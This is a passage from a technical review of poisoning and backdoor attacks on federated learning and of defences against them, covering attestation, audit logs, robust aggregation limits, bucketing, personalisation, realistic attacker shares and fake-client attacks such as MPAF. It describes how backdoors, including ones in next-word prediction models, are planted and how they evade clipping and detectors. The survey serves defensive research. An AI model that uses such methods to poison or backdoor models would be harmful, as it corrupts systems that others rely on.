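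Attestation proves which program the server is running, but not that the program's detector is any good. The client also has to trust whoever checks the quote. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves use Amazon's own attestation service, according to *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (2022), so the client still has to trust the cloud provider that the hardware was supposed to keep out. *A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (2025) reports that the trust arrangements behind attestation in public clouds often differ from what users might expect. Anyone who extracts the signing key from a chip can also forge quotes, and the Foreshadow attack of 2018 extracted such keys from Intel's SGX.

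Clients can use the same hardware to prove that they ran the prescribed training program, which would prevent them from sending made-up updates. The measurement can include data as well as code, so a hospital could show that it used the same dataset in every round, but not that the labels were correct.

### Keeping records that can identify an attacker

If an attack gets through, the operator needs to find out who was responsible. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mohammed et al., 2026) reviews the field with a focus on accountability and describes four places where cryptography can help. At enrolment, verified identities make it harder for one attacker to pose as many clients. At submission, a signature ties each update to a client and round. Before aggregation, the server can check that updates are admissible, as RoFL and EIFFeL do. Afterwards, the server can publish a proof that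 it combined them correctly.

The last of these matters because the server may be the attacker. It could ignore honest clients, change their weights or send different models to different clients, which would let it plant a backdoor for one group only. It can also use inconsistent models to bypass secure aggregation and learn about individual clients. Ma and colleagues suggest that each client send the committee a hash of the model it received, so that the committee can exclude clients whose hash differs from the majority's. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) requires the server to commit to the list of clients' public keys in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes in which changing one entry changes the final value. Signed messages also record which clients' updates the server included.

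In a simple record, each client could sign the round number, the hash of the model it received and the hash of its update. The server would add this entry to a log, and the client would keep a receipt. Each entry would also contain the hash of the one before, so nobody could change an old entry without changing all later ones. For 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, the hashes of the updates take up about 3 megabytes, while the updates themselves could take up terabytes.

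Storing hashes instead of full updates saves space, but investigators cannot recover an update from its hash. If they discover a backdoor months later, they have to ask each client for its old updates. They can use the hashes to detect a client that hands over something different, but a client can claim to have deleted the files. Even a complete record might show only that a malicious update came from a particular hospital's computer, and not whether the hospital or an intruder controlled it.

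Mohammed and colleagues see records as a complement to other defences, not a replacement, and think they suit high-stakes or cross-silo systems better than systems with millions of phones. Their comparison is qualitative, and they leave open which kinds of evidence auditors and investigators would find useful.

### Honest computation on dishonest data

A client that trains exactly as instructed on falsely labelled photographs can produce a valid proof and a genuine hardware quote. Every method in this family has this limit, however efficient the cryptography becomes. Advocates reply that proofs still prevent the strongest attacks, in which a client sends any update it likes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed far fewer malicious clients for this kind of attack, called model poisoning, than for data poisoning.

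Lycklama and colleagues tested this argument by limiting the length of clients' updates, which stopped model replacement in a single round. They then let one malicious client take part in every round, alongside 29 honest clients for handwritten digits or 39 for CIFAR-10. Without a limit, the attacker made the model classify sevens as ones more than 95% of the time and green cars as birds more than 80% of the time. With a limit of 1.5 times the median length, both attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The difference between model poisoning and data poisoning under the limit was fairly small.

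The same limit did not stop attacks on rarer inputs. The attacker taught the model to misread European-style sevens half of the time after 75 rounds, and to misclassify Southwest Airlines planes half of the time after 500. Data poisoning was at least about half as effective as model poisoning. Lycklama and colleagues explain that a model has to learn from rare examples to be accurate, and it learns false ones in the same way. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also stop the model from learning unusual but genuine cases.

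They still recommend limits, because an attacker in a large network of phones is unlikely to be selected in round after round. This is a good argument for phones but not for hospitals, which take part in every round. The attacker also does not have to find a naturally rare input. When Lycklama and colleagues added a small pattern of pixels to ordinary images, the images behaved like rare ones, and the backdoor's success rose by more than 85% for digits and 25% for photographs.

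## Can malicious updates be told apart from unusual data?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the sentence "pasta from Astoria is delicious" as a backdoor. An honest user who often types that sentence would send much the same update as the attacker's client. The server therefore risks excluding the honest user's data if it removes such updates, and helping the attacker if it keeps them.

Some researchers hold that malicious updates share a pattern that better statistics will find. *STAR-FL* (2026) relies on malicious clients having a common goal, which makes their updates more alike than those of honest clients. It reduces each client's last-layer update to a few main directions of variation, groups the results and checks how similar the updates in each group are. *GShield* (2025) learns what honest updates look like by clustering them and fitting a normal distribution. Its designers say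 it needs no clean data and no assumptions about how the clients' data are distributed.

Others reply that an honest client with rare data and an attacker can send exactly the same update, so no calculation on the updates can tell the two apart. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) formalised this argument as a theorem in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*.

### The error that no method can avoid

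Suppose ten hospitals are choosing one shared parameter, and the best value is the mean of what the honest hospitals want. Nine want 0 and the tenth asks for 10. If the tenth is malicious, the right answer is 0. If it is honest and has unusual patients, the right answer is 1. The server receives the same ten values either way, so it has to give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. Records from earlier rounds do not help, because the tenth hospital asks for 10 in every round whether it is honest or not.

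Karimireddy and colleagues measure the differences between honest clients by ζ², a bound on the average squared distance between a client's gradient and the honest mean. If a share δ of the clients may be malicious, they proved that for any training method there are cases in which the final model has

‖∇f‖² of at least the order of δζ²

where ∇f is the gradient of the honest clients' average loss and would be zero at the best model. In the hospital example, δ is 0.1 and ζ² is 9 if everyone is honest, so δζ² is 0.9. The unavoidable squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, which is of that order. Longer training does not reduce it. Client momentum doesn't either, because it averages out the noise in each client's gradients and leaves the differences between clients as they were.

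The theorem means that a defence that assumes nothing about the clients' data, as GShield is presented as doing, cannot work for all data and all attacks. It doesn't rule out detectors that work on particular tasks. Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that a suitable robust method keeps the error to the order of δζ², so attackers who hide among similar clients can do little harm to average accuracy.

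### Mixing updates before comparing them

Many robust rules do worse than the theorem requires because they are designed to find a typical client, and there may not be one. If eleven clients send +1 and ten send −1, the mean is about 0.05, but the median is +1 and Krum returns either +1 or −1.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups of size s, and applies a robust rule to the averages. In the example, about half of all pairs contain one client of each kind and average to 0, so the median of the pair averages is usually 0.

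Bucketing averages client updates in groups of s, which on average divides the variance between honest inputs by s. It can also multiply the malicious share by up to s, because one attacker can corrupt a whole bucket. With five attackers among 25 clients, groups of two give 13 buckets, of which at most five are corrupt. Groups of three give nine buckets, and the attackers corrupt a majority if each lands in a different one.

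The researchers tested bucketing in pairs on MNIST, with different digits on different clients. In one test, all 20 clients were honest, but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, five of the 25 clients were malicious and copied one honest client's updates, which gave that client too much influence. The table gives accuracy without bucketing, then with it.

| Rule | No attackers, rare digits | Copying attack |
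|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% / 98.7% | 92.7% / 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% / 93.3% | 37.3% / 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% / 95.6% | 64.3% / 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% / 97.3% | 78.9% / 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% / 98.8% | 91.5% / 92.6% |

In the copying attack, every malicious update is a copy of an honest client's update, so its contents can't distinguish it from an honest one. A server could look for duplicates, but a defence like FoolsGold would also exclude the honest client that the attackers had copied.

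*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that random buckets sometimes fail to reduce the differences between updates at all, and that attackers can do the most damage in those rounds. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it. In the paper's experiments, this gave smaller errors than bucketing. But an honest update far from all the others may be included only in its own average, so mixing can still leave out a client with rare data.

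### Why fewer than half can be too many

Robust aggregation is supposed to work as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that the limit is lower when clients' data differ. They assume that the average squared distance between honest clients' gradients and their mean is at most

G² + B²‖∇f‖²

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, and B measures how fast disagreement grows as the model moves away from it. No method can guarantee a useful result unless the malicious share f/n is below

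1 / (2 + B²)

Below that limit, the loss can still exceed the best possible loss by at least

(1/8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

where μ is the curvature of the loss. If B is 0, the limit is the familiar one half. If B² is 2, it is a quarter. For 100 clients, the middle factor in the second formula is as follows.

| Malicious clients | B² = 0 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
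| 24 | 0.46 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 0.50 | No guarantee possible |

The proof shows why a minority of attackers can be enough. It divides the clients into two opposed groups of f and a remainder for which the outcome makes little difference. One group is malicious, but the server can't tell which. If 25 hospitals treat a rare disease and 50 have almost no data on it, 25 attackers are enough because they equal the number of hospitals that do have data.

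Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients a single MNIST digit and added attackers that reversed the sign of their updates. Krum, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median, all with nearest-neighbour mixing, failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. This fits the theory but does not show that every rule would fail at that point, since the rules tested are not known to reach the theoretical limit. Large differences between honest clients do not always cause failure. In a small regression task with seven honest clients holding one data point each, the trimmed mean with mixing still worked against three attackers.

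The lower bounds can be avoided if G is 0, meaning that one model suits every honest client perfectly. As training approaches that model, the honest gradients all shrink to zero, so attackers stand out more and more. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the best model if B and the malicious share are small enough. They expect G to be 0 for most modern networks, which have enough parameters to fit everybody's data. That seems too optimistic for a keyboard model, because users may want different words after the same sentence.

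### The same defence on more varied data

Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of clients malicious, dividing the data among clients in two ways. The first method, which Fang and colleagues had used, sorts clients into groups that each favour one class. Clients in the same group have similar data, and all clients hold about the same amount. The second draws random proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, so clients differ widely in how many images they have and in which classes. Khan and colleagues found the second method closer to real federated datasets.

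| Division of the data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the Fang attack |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, least uneven | 89% | 84% |
| Groups, most uneven | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, least uneven | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, most uneven | 86% | 59% |

Under the stronger attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, accuracy in the last case fell to 51%. Without an attack, accuracy was only two points lower with the most uneven Dirichlet division than with the least uneven one, so an operator could easily miss how vulnerable the system had become. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu had already found in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) that as clients' data diverge, bias and vulnerability to attack can worsen much more than accuracy does.

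Detectors also struggle to tell malicious updates from unusual data. Khan and colleagues ran FLDetector on data with slightly altered images or labels. It made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, but on FEMNIST, where each client has one person's handwriting, it flagged no clients and so missed every malicious one. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates on FEMNIST are further apart, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. This is plausible, but FEMNIST is also a harder task, with 62 classes instead of ten, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

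*Coward* examined clients with very different data and found that the malicious client's gradients were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients. Some honest clients with large, lopsided datasets had far more extreme gradients, so a filter for long updates would have removed honest clients instead of the malicious one.

### When the plain mean does better

If robust rules mistake unusual clients for attackers, using no defence may be better. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that this can happen under certain conditions in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. The malicious clients may change their labels but must otherwise train as instructed, which keeps their gradients within some distance A of the mean of the honest clients' gradients. The honest clients must also differ enough that A is at most of the same order of magnitude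 as ξ, the distance from that mean to the most unusual honest client's gradient.

The mean then has a lasting error of order δ²ξ², and no method that ignores clients' identities can improve on that. The bound for the trimmed mean is δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)², which is about six times as large when 30% of clients are malicious (δ = 0.3), ignoring constant factors.

Peng and colleagues compared the mean with several defences in experiments where one of ten clients replaced each MNIST label y with 9 − y, with a given probability. One of the defences, LFighter, is designed to detect label flipping and discards the smaller and denser cluster of gradients.

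| Differences between clients | Labels flipped | Mean | Trimmed mean | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100% | 94.2% | 92.7% | 94.3% |
| Large | 100% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.5% |
| Very large | 80% | 91.6% | 78.7% | 83.1% |
| Very large | 100% | 83.1% | 75.1% | 94.0% |
| Extreme | 0% | 94.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% |
| Extreme | 100% | 85.1% | 72.6% | 81.6% |

The mean beat the trimmed mean in every row, but LFighter beat the mean by about 11 points in two of them. So an attack's signature can still be detectable when clients differ quite a lot, if the attack is crude enough. In the row with no flipped labels, the trimmed mean scored more than 14 points below the mean because it discarded values from honest clients.

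A server that uses the mean has to be sure that attackers will only change labels. Cryptographic proofs or secure hardware could provide that assurance, so Peng and colleagues' result is most useful when combined with them. The result also concerns average error, so it offers no protection against backdoors.

### The cost to honest minorities

A defence that mistakes unusual data for an attack does the most harm to the clients whose data the model most needs. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) observes that existing methods often favour clients whose data match the dominant pattern and undervalue or exclude clients with rare data. A hospital that serves a small ethnic group might take part in every round and still get a model that works badly for its patients.

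Attacks also hurt minority classes more, even when the defence excludes nobody unfairly. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class except one and used the trimmed mean as the defence. The Fang attack reduced accuracy on the common class from 86% to 64%. Average accuracy across all ten classes fell from 52% to 27%, so the average for the other nine fell from about 48% to about 23%. Overall accuracy was still 48% because the common class dominated it.

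One remedy is to give more weight to clients that the model serves badly, but attackers can exploit this because a client with false labels also has a high loss and so looks like a neglected minority. *FedPCA* (2025) reports a weighting method that gives more influence to clients with rare data and less to those with mislabelled data, which other methods did not do consistently. However, the paper tested the method on clients with bad labels, and an attacker who imitates a client with rare data is probably harder to detect.

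### Giving each client its own model

Personalised learning avoids some of these decisions by dropping the requirement that everyone use the same model. In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, train a shared model w as usual, while each client k also trains a private model v by minimising

Fₖ(v) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖²

Fₖ is the loss on the client's own data, and λ sets how strongly the private model is pulled toward the shared one. With λ = 0 the client learns alone, and with a very large λ it uses the shared model. Suppose the best value of some parameter on a client's own data is 2, but attackers have pushed the shared value to 10. If Fₖ is half the squared distance from 2, the client ends up at 6 with λ = 1 and at about 2.7 with λ = 0.1. An honest client with unusual data can also keep what it has learned, even if the server ignores its updates.

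Li and colleagues compared Ditto on FEMNIST with a shared model, with clients learning alone, and with TERM, a method that favours clients with high losses. These are the average accuracies for honest clients:

| Attack | Shared model | Alone | TERM | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 62.8% | 80.9% | 83.4% |
| False labels, 20% of clients | 77.3% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 80.2% |
| False labels, 80% of clients | 57.4% | 60.7% | 47.8% | 67.2% |
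| Model replacement, 20% of clients | 31.4% | 62.0% | 29.9% | 61.3% |

TERM's results show how a method meant to be fair can help attackers. Ditto did better, and without an attack it also reduced the spread in accuracy between clients. Under model replacement, though, it did no better than each client learning alone. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues, 2024) derives conditions under which full collaboration is worse than a personalised model, and calculates how far clients should reduce their collaboration as their data become more different or the number of attackers grows.

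Ditto's clients have to choose λ, and Li and colleagues assume that clients can tell whether an attack is strong. The paper leaves backdoors to future work. Ditto is unlikely to help much against them, because a client that has never seen the trigger has no data with which to correct the shared model's response to it. Each client also has to keep its private model between rounds, which is easier for hospitals than for phones.

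### Evidence that would settle it

The theorems rule out a universal detector, so the remaining question is how often real honest clients resemble attackers who are trying to imitate them. Most experiments do not test this, because they choose the attack and the unusual clients separately. A better test would use data from real clients and pair each honest client that has rare data with an attacker who knows how the detector works and has the same data except for some false labels. If the detector excluded the attackers far more often than their honest counterparts on several tasks, there would be good reason to believe that malicious updates have a detectable signature.

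If it excluded both about equally often, the server would need information from outside the updates, such as clean data or someone to check the labels. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) suggests that defences may need such a trusted signal when clients differ strongly. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) recommends varying how much clients' data differ and how often attackers take part, and reporting how results differ between clients as well as attack success. Knowing G and B for a working federated system would also help. Allouah and colleagues could only estimate them roughly, even for MNIST, so nobody can yet say whether the breakdown point for a real group of hospitals is closer to 45% or 10%.

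## How many clients could an attacker control in practice?

Many of the experiments described so far gave the attacker at least a fifth of the clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients, as some attacks assume, would control 250 million phones. Even a quarter of a percent would be 2.5 million. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue that researchers have studied attackers far more powerful than any real one is likely to be. It concludes that large deployments are already hard to poison, even when their defences are very simple. The argument covers only untargeted attacks and is stronger for phones than for hospitals.

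### What it costs to control real phones

A model poisoner has to take over the software on each phone. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or break into a popular app or a code library that apps use. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware tools and Android's own checks, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with a training program that changes often. A team with that much access could make money more easily from stolen passwords, bank fraud or ransomware.

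Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore put the realistic share of compromised clients at no more than 0.01% for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which does not require control of the phone's software. Out of a billion phones, that is 100,000 and one million. Buying 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, which might deter a criminal with easier ways to make money, but not a government. The percentages come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones.

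The paper's introduction gives these accuracies for plain averaging. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records, which the model sorts into 100 customer types.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, with a loss of about 2 points from model poisoning and 5 from data poisoning. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. It matters because a model that loses 10 points to a few clients would be hard to call robust.

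Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the losses as very low. Yet to explain why untargeted attacks matter, they imagine a company that lowers a competitor's accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82%. They call that drop significant and say it is hard to notice because the competitor does not know what accuracy it could have reached. By that standard, some of the losses in the table are also significant.

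Plain averaging withstands these attacks because the server rarely selects a compromised client. The FEMNIST test had 34,000 clients, of which 50 took part in each of 500 rounds. With 0.01% of clients compromised, the server would receive only two or three malicious updates during training, and honest clients can repair the damage in the rounds between them.

This protection depends on small rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives 5,000 phones as the upper end of its range for a round. At that size, about 39% of rounds would include at least one attacker if attackers still controlled 0.01% of phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger rounds make model poisoning more effective against plain averaging, because a single update of unlimited size can stop the model from learning.

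It also matters when the server selects the attacker. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) objects that a compromised client can do great damage near the end of training, when honest clients have no time to repair it. Shejwalkar and colleagues' figures would not show this damage, because they record the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. A server could go back to that better model, but only if it detected the damage.

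### How much a simple limit helps

The case is much stronger when the server clips long updates. In the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one point with clipping and a realistic share of compromised clients. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did equally well but needed more computation. When 0.1% of clients carried out model poisoning for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5% with clipping and not at all with the other two rules. Limiting how much data each client may use was enough against data poisoning. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even poisoned datasets 1,000 times the normal size did negligible harm when at most 1% of clients were compromised.

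So few attackers have little effect because clipping limits the size of each client's update. If 0.01% of the clients in an average round are malicious, they can move the model by at most 0.0001 times the clipping limit per round. Over 1,000 rounds, this adds up to at most a tenth of the clipping limit, even if honest clients undo none of it.

The same calculation suggests that clipping also protects large networks of phones against many backdoors, although Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors. In the experiment by Lycklama and colleagues, one attacker among 40 clients needed 500 rounds to make the model misclassify half of the Southwest planes. An attacker with 0.01% of clients would need 125,000 rounds to have the same total influence on the model. The comparison is rough because a better attack needs less influence and honest training weakens the backdoor.

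In a separate, larger simulation, Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with each of its roughly 300,000 users as a client. The server selected 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds and took the plain mean of their updates. The Fang attack did significant damage when 20% of clients were malicious, but an attacker would have to control about 60,000 devices to reach that share. The attack had no effect when few enough clients were malicious.

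The paper gives the threshold as 5% and, shortly afterwards, as 2%. The lower figure is safer to use, and it would still allow the attacker almost 6,000 devices.

Random selection cannot be the main reason for this result, because if 2% of clients are malicious, about 64% of rounds with 50 clients include at least one. A more likely reason is that the attack, unlike that of Shejwalkar and colleagues, did not send enormous updates, which are the mean's greatest weakness. The server also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so even an enormous update might have moved the model less than it would under FedAvg. The experiment shows that one strong attack failed at realistic shares of malicious clients, but not that the mean is safe at those shares.

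Whether real systems limit updates therefore matters more than whether they use Krum. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 14 federated learning platforms and found a robust aggregation rule listed for only three: IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower. They classify six of the 14, including Flower, purely as simulators, so only two of the eight platforms intended for real deployments have such a rule listed.

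This count may understate the platforms' protection, because 12 of the 14 list differential privacy, which involves clipping whole updates when it protects whole clients. But users may never switch on a feature that a platform offers.

### Backdoors under random selection

Chen and colleagues also tested whether backdoors survive more realistic conditions. They simulated 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and the server randomly selected 10 clients per round. The clients had different mixtures of data. Those with slow devices trained for less time, and those with poor connections sometimes failed to deliver their updates. The attackers could not see honest clients' updates.

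Under ideal conditions, with similar clients and reliable connections, several attacks worked almost every time on many of the datasets. Under the realistic conditions, the results varied widely:

- On CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.
- On hospital records from Texas, the edge-case attack, which uses rare inputs, remained effective. DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse.
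- On shopping records, DBA reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but main-task accuracy collapsed at the same point. An operator would have noticed.

More malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger, and success often fluctuated from round to round. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments overstated the risk but that backdoors remain a real threat. They tested no defences, so the successful attacks might have failed against clipping. They also left out their results for Byzantine attacks because they were incomplete, so the paper provides no evidence for or against Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusions on untargeted poisoning.

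Some of the weak results may come from the rules of the test. Chen and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker would not enlarge its updates, because this harms main-task accuracy. But model replacement depends on enlarging the update, so we would expect it to fail if they applied the rule to that attack as well.

They attribute the difference between the two conditions partly to random selection. Their example is a client that takes part in 10% of rounds. The chance that the server selects it in five given consecutive rounds is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. This is a fair criticism of experiments in which the attacker takes part whenever it likes.

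The example understates the attacker's chances. An attacker with 10 of the 100 clients can use any of them, so it has at least one client in about 67% of rounds. The chance that it has at least one in each of five given consecutive rounds is about 13%. If honest training erases the backdoor slowly, the attacker may not need consecutive rounds.

Random selection may also explain less of the difference than Chen and colleagues suggest. They define the ideal and realistic conditions by how much clients differ in their data, devices and connections, and they describe random selection as part of the setup for every attack. If it also applied under ideal conditions, backdoors can succeed almost every time despite random selection, and the differences between clients made the backdoors unreliable under realistic conditions.

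The simulation is closer to a medium-sized group of organisations than to a network of phones. In the CIFAR-10 test, one malicious client among 100 would take part in about 200 of the 2,000 rounds and make up a tenth of the clients each time, whereas one phone among ten million might never take part.

### Fake clients

An attacker may not have to hijack any phones. Cao and Gong point out that free emulators, programs that imitate a phone on an ordinary computer, can run many copies at once, and each copy could join the training as a client. These fake clients have no real data, but their attack, MPAF, does not need any. The attacker chooses a useless model w′, for instance one with random parameters, and in every round each fake client sends

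λ(w′ − wₜ)

where wₜ is the current shared model and λ is a large number. All the fake clients pull towards the same useless model in every round, so their pushes add up instead of cancelling out. PoisonedFL, which also coordinates its clients across rounds, can use either fake or compromised ones.

Cao and Gong tested the MPAF attack with 1,000 genuine clients. Ten fake clients were enough to reduce the accuracy of plain averaging to that of random guessing. With 100, the attack reduced the accuracy of the trimmed mean on the Purchase dataset by 32%, even though the server was given the number of fake clients. Clipping helped, but on Fashion-MNIST the trimmed mean with clipping still reached at most 68% accuracy under attack, compared with 85% without an attack or clipping.

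Fake clients are more dangerous when the attacker has stolen a few examples of real clients' data. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) propose an attack in which the attacker compromises a handful of real clients and trains an image generator on their data. The fake clients use the generated images to work out malicious updates tailored to the server's defence. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when the server combined updates using the median and 20% of all clients were malicious. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

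| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

With the help of one compromised client, the fake clients therefore did almost as much harm as 200 compromised clients, at about an eightieth of the cost. Mozaffari and colleagues assume these costs rather than taking them from market prices. They suppose that a hijacked device such as a traffic camera costs $1 and that only one in 100 has the target application with real data on it, so each useful compromised client costs $100.

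The cost also grows with the size of the deployment. To control 20% of the clients, an attacker would need 2,500 fake clients for an app with 10,000 genuine users, but 250 million for Gboard. Even at $1 each, the Gboard attack would cost $250 million, not counting the cost of getting past any checks on who may join.

Phones take part in Google's federated learning anonymously, so the server cannot verify their owners. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) explains that Google instead uses Android's remote attestation, which helps to ensure that only genuine devices and apps take part. The paper claims only "some protection" against poisoning. Attestation can keep out emulators, but the keyboard app on a genuine phone will still learn from false text that its owner types.

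Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep fake clients out. If an attacker can run millions of fake accounts, they say, the provider should fix that before using federated learning. The advice is sensible, but their conclusion then depends on good admission checks. They themselves cite a CNN report from November 2019 that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Gboard and Siri can resist large numbers of fake clients, but think that applications built on other companies' code may not.

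Fake clients could also take part more often than their share of installations would imply. A real phone may have to be idle, charging and on wi-fi before the server can select it, while an emulator can be set to report that it always meets these conditions. If honest phones are available a tenth of the time, fake clients that make up 1% of those registered would make up about 9% of those available, so an estimate based on the share of all installations would be too low.

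### Groups in which every member counts

Percentages such as 0.01% don't apply to a group of ten hospitals, where a single malicious client is 10% of every round. The risk for such a group depends on how likely an attacker is to control even one member. If each hospital independently has a 1% chance of an intruder or dishonest insider during training, the chance of at least one is about 10% in a group of ten and 63% in a group of 100.

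Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical in these groups. The members are bound by contracts, have professionals maintain their software, and would risk criminal charges if they attacked one another. An outsider would have to stay inside a bank's systems for a long time, whereas large data breaches are usually short and involve only the theft of information.

These are good reasons to expect few attacks, but the point about time does not apply to every backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one malicious client in one round for their model-replacement attack, although clipping makes this much harder. Contracts also do little to deter an intruder nobody can identify.

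Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning among 50 organisations. They placed poisoned records from individual patients or customers either evenly across the organisations or in a few of them, and found no effect on accuracy even with plain averaging. When the poison was concentrated, the many honest organisations outweighed the few corrupted ones. With only ten organisations, however, one corrupted organisation would supply 10% of the updates rather than 2%. The test also measured only general accuracy, so it could have missed a backdoor.

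### Attacks that need very few clients

Even the 0.01% limit may be enough for a backdoor if the server does not clip updates. The word-prediction test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the same proportion, with 8 malicious clients among 80,000. Neurotoxin worked against a server that did clip, with 0.05% of the updates malicious.

Chen and colleagues object that such experiments let attackers take part in chosen rounds. In a real deployment, random selection might spread the same number of malicious updates over thousands of rounds, which would give honest clients more time to erase the backdoor between malicious updates. A backdoor based on rare inputs is the most likely to survive this, so Shejwalkar and colleagues' results are not evidence that phones are safe from backdoors.

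An attacker who compromises the clients' software could control a far larger share of clients than any of these percentages. If a malicious update to a code library reached every phone that used it, the attacker might control most of the clients at once. Attestation might not help, because each phone would be running the genuine, published app. Krum, the median and detectors that need an honest majority would then favour the attacker's model updates. FLTrust could in principle still work if the server's reference data and software were clean.

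Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that an insider who could reach so many clients could probably control the server too, which would make defences on the server irrelevant. Their argument is plausible for someone inside the company that runs both the app and the training. It is less convincing for an outside supplier who has a library running on the phones but no access to the server.

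## How the defence families compare in common tests and against informed attackers

The five families of defence trust different things, so they also need different things and fail in different ways.

| Family | What the server trusts | What it needs | Under secure aggregation | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation | An honest majority in every round | Each client's update, and often a limit on the number of attackers | Rarely works; needs special protocols or several servers | Little computation, but some accuracy when clients differ | Attackers move together within the honest spread |
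| Detectors | A visible difference between malicious and honest updates | Each client's update, and sometimes its history | Rarely work; need several servers or secure hardware | Honest clients lost to false alarms | Attackers imitate honest clients |
| Clean reference data | The source of the data | A small set of clean examples that resemble the clients' data | Works only for tests that clients can prove they pass | Collecting and labelling the examples | The examples lack the trigger or do not match the clients' data |
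| Limits and repair | That attackers are few or, for repair, that the clean data are sound | A suitable limit; for repair, clean data or stored updates | Clipping works with proofs of length; fine-tuning needs only the combined model | Low for clipping; thousands of models for some certificates | Small pushes add up over many rounds |
| Proofs and hardware | Cryptography, separate servers or a chip maker | Special protocols or processors, and a rule to enforce | Work | From seconds to more than half an hour per round in published tests | Clients train correctly on false data |

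Many methods, such as FLAME, belong to more than one family.

The table does not show how well the families work. Most figures in earlier sections come from each method's inventors, who chose their own attacks, models and shares of malicious clients, but two benchmarks from 2025, BackFed and FLPoison, run many defences through the same tests. Neither covers proofs or secure hardware, which enforce a rule that has to be chosen separately.

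### Common tests with uninformed attackers

*BackFed*, by Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, covers only backdoors. In its main experiments, 100 clients held uneven mixtures of CIFAR-10 images, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients and started after the model had converged. The attack lasted 300 rounds, and honest training then continued for another 300 to show how long the backdoor survived. The malicious clients could share triggers and updates, but they did not know the server's aggregation rule. The server had no clean data, so the results do not include FLTrust.

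The table shows the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The last column shows the main-task accuracy of a model trained with each rule from the start and never attacked.

| Server's rule | Fixed pattern | Divided trigger (DBA) | Edge cases | A3FL | IBA | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 9.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% | 73.3% |
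| Median | 59.5% | 16.2% | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100% | 54.1% |
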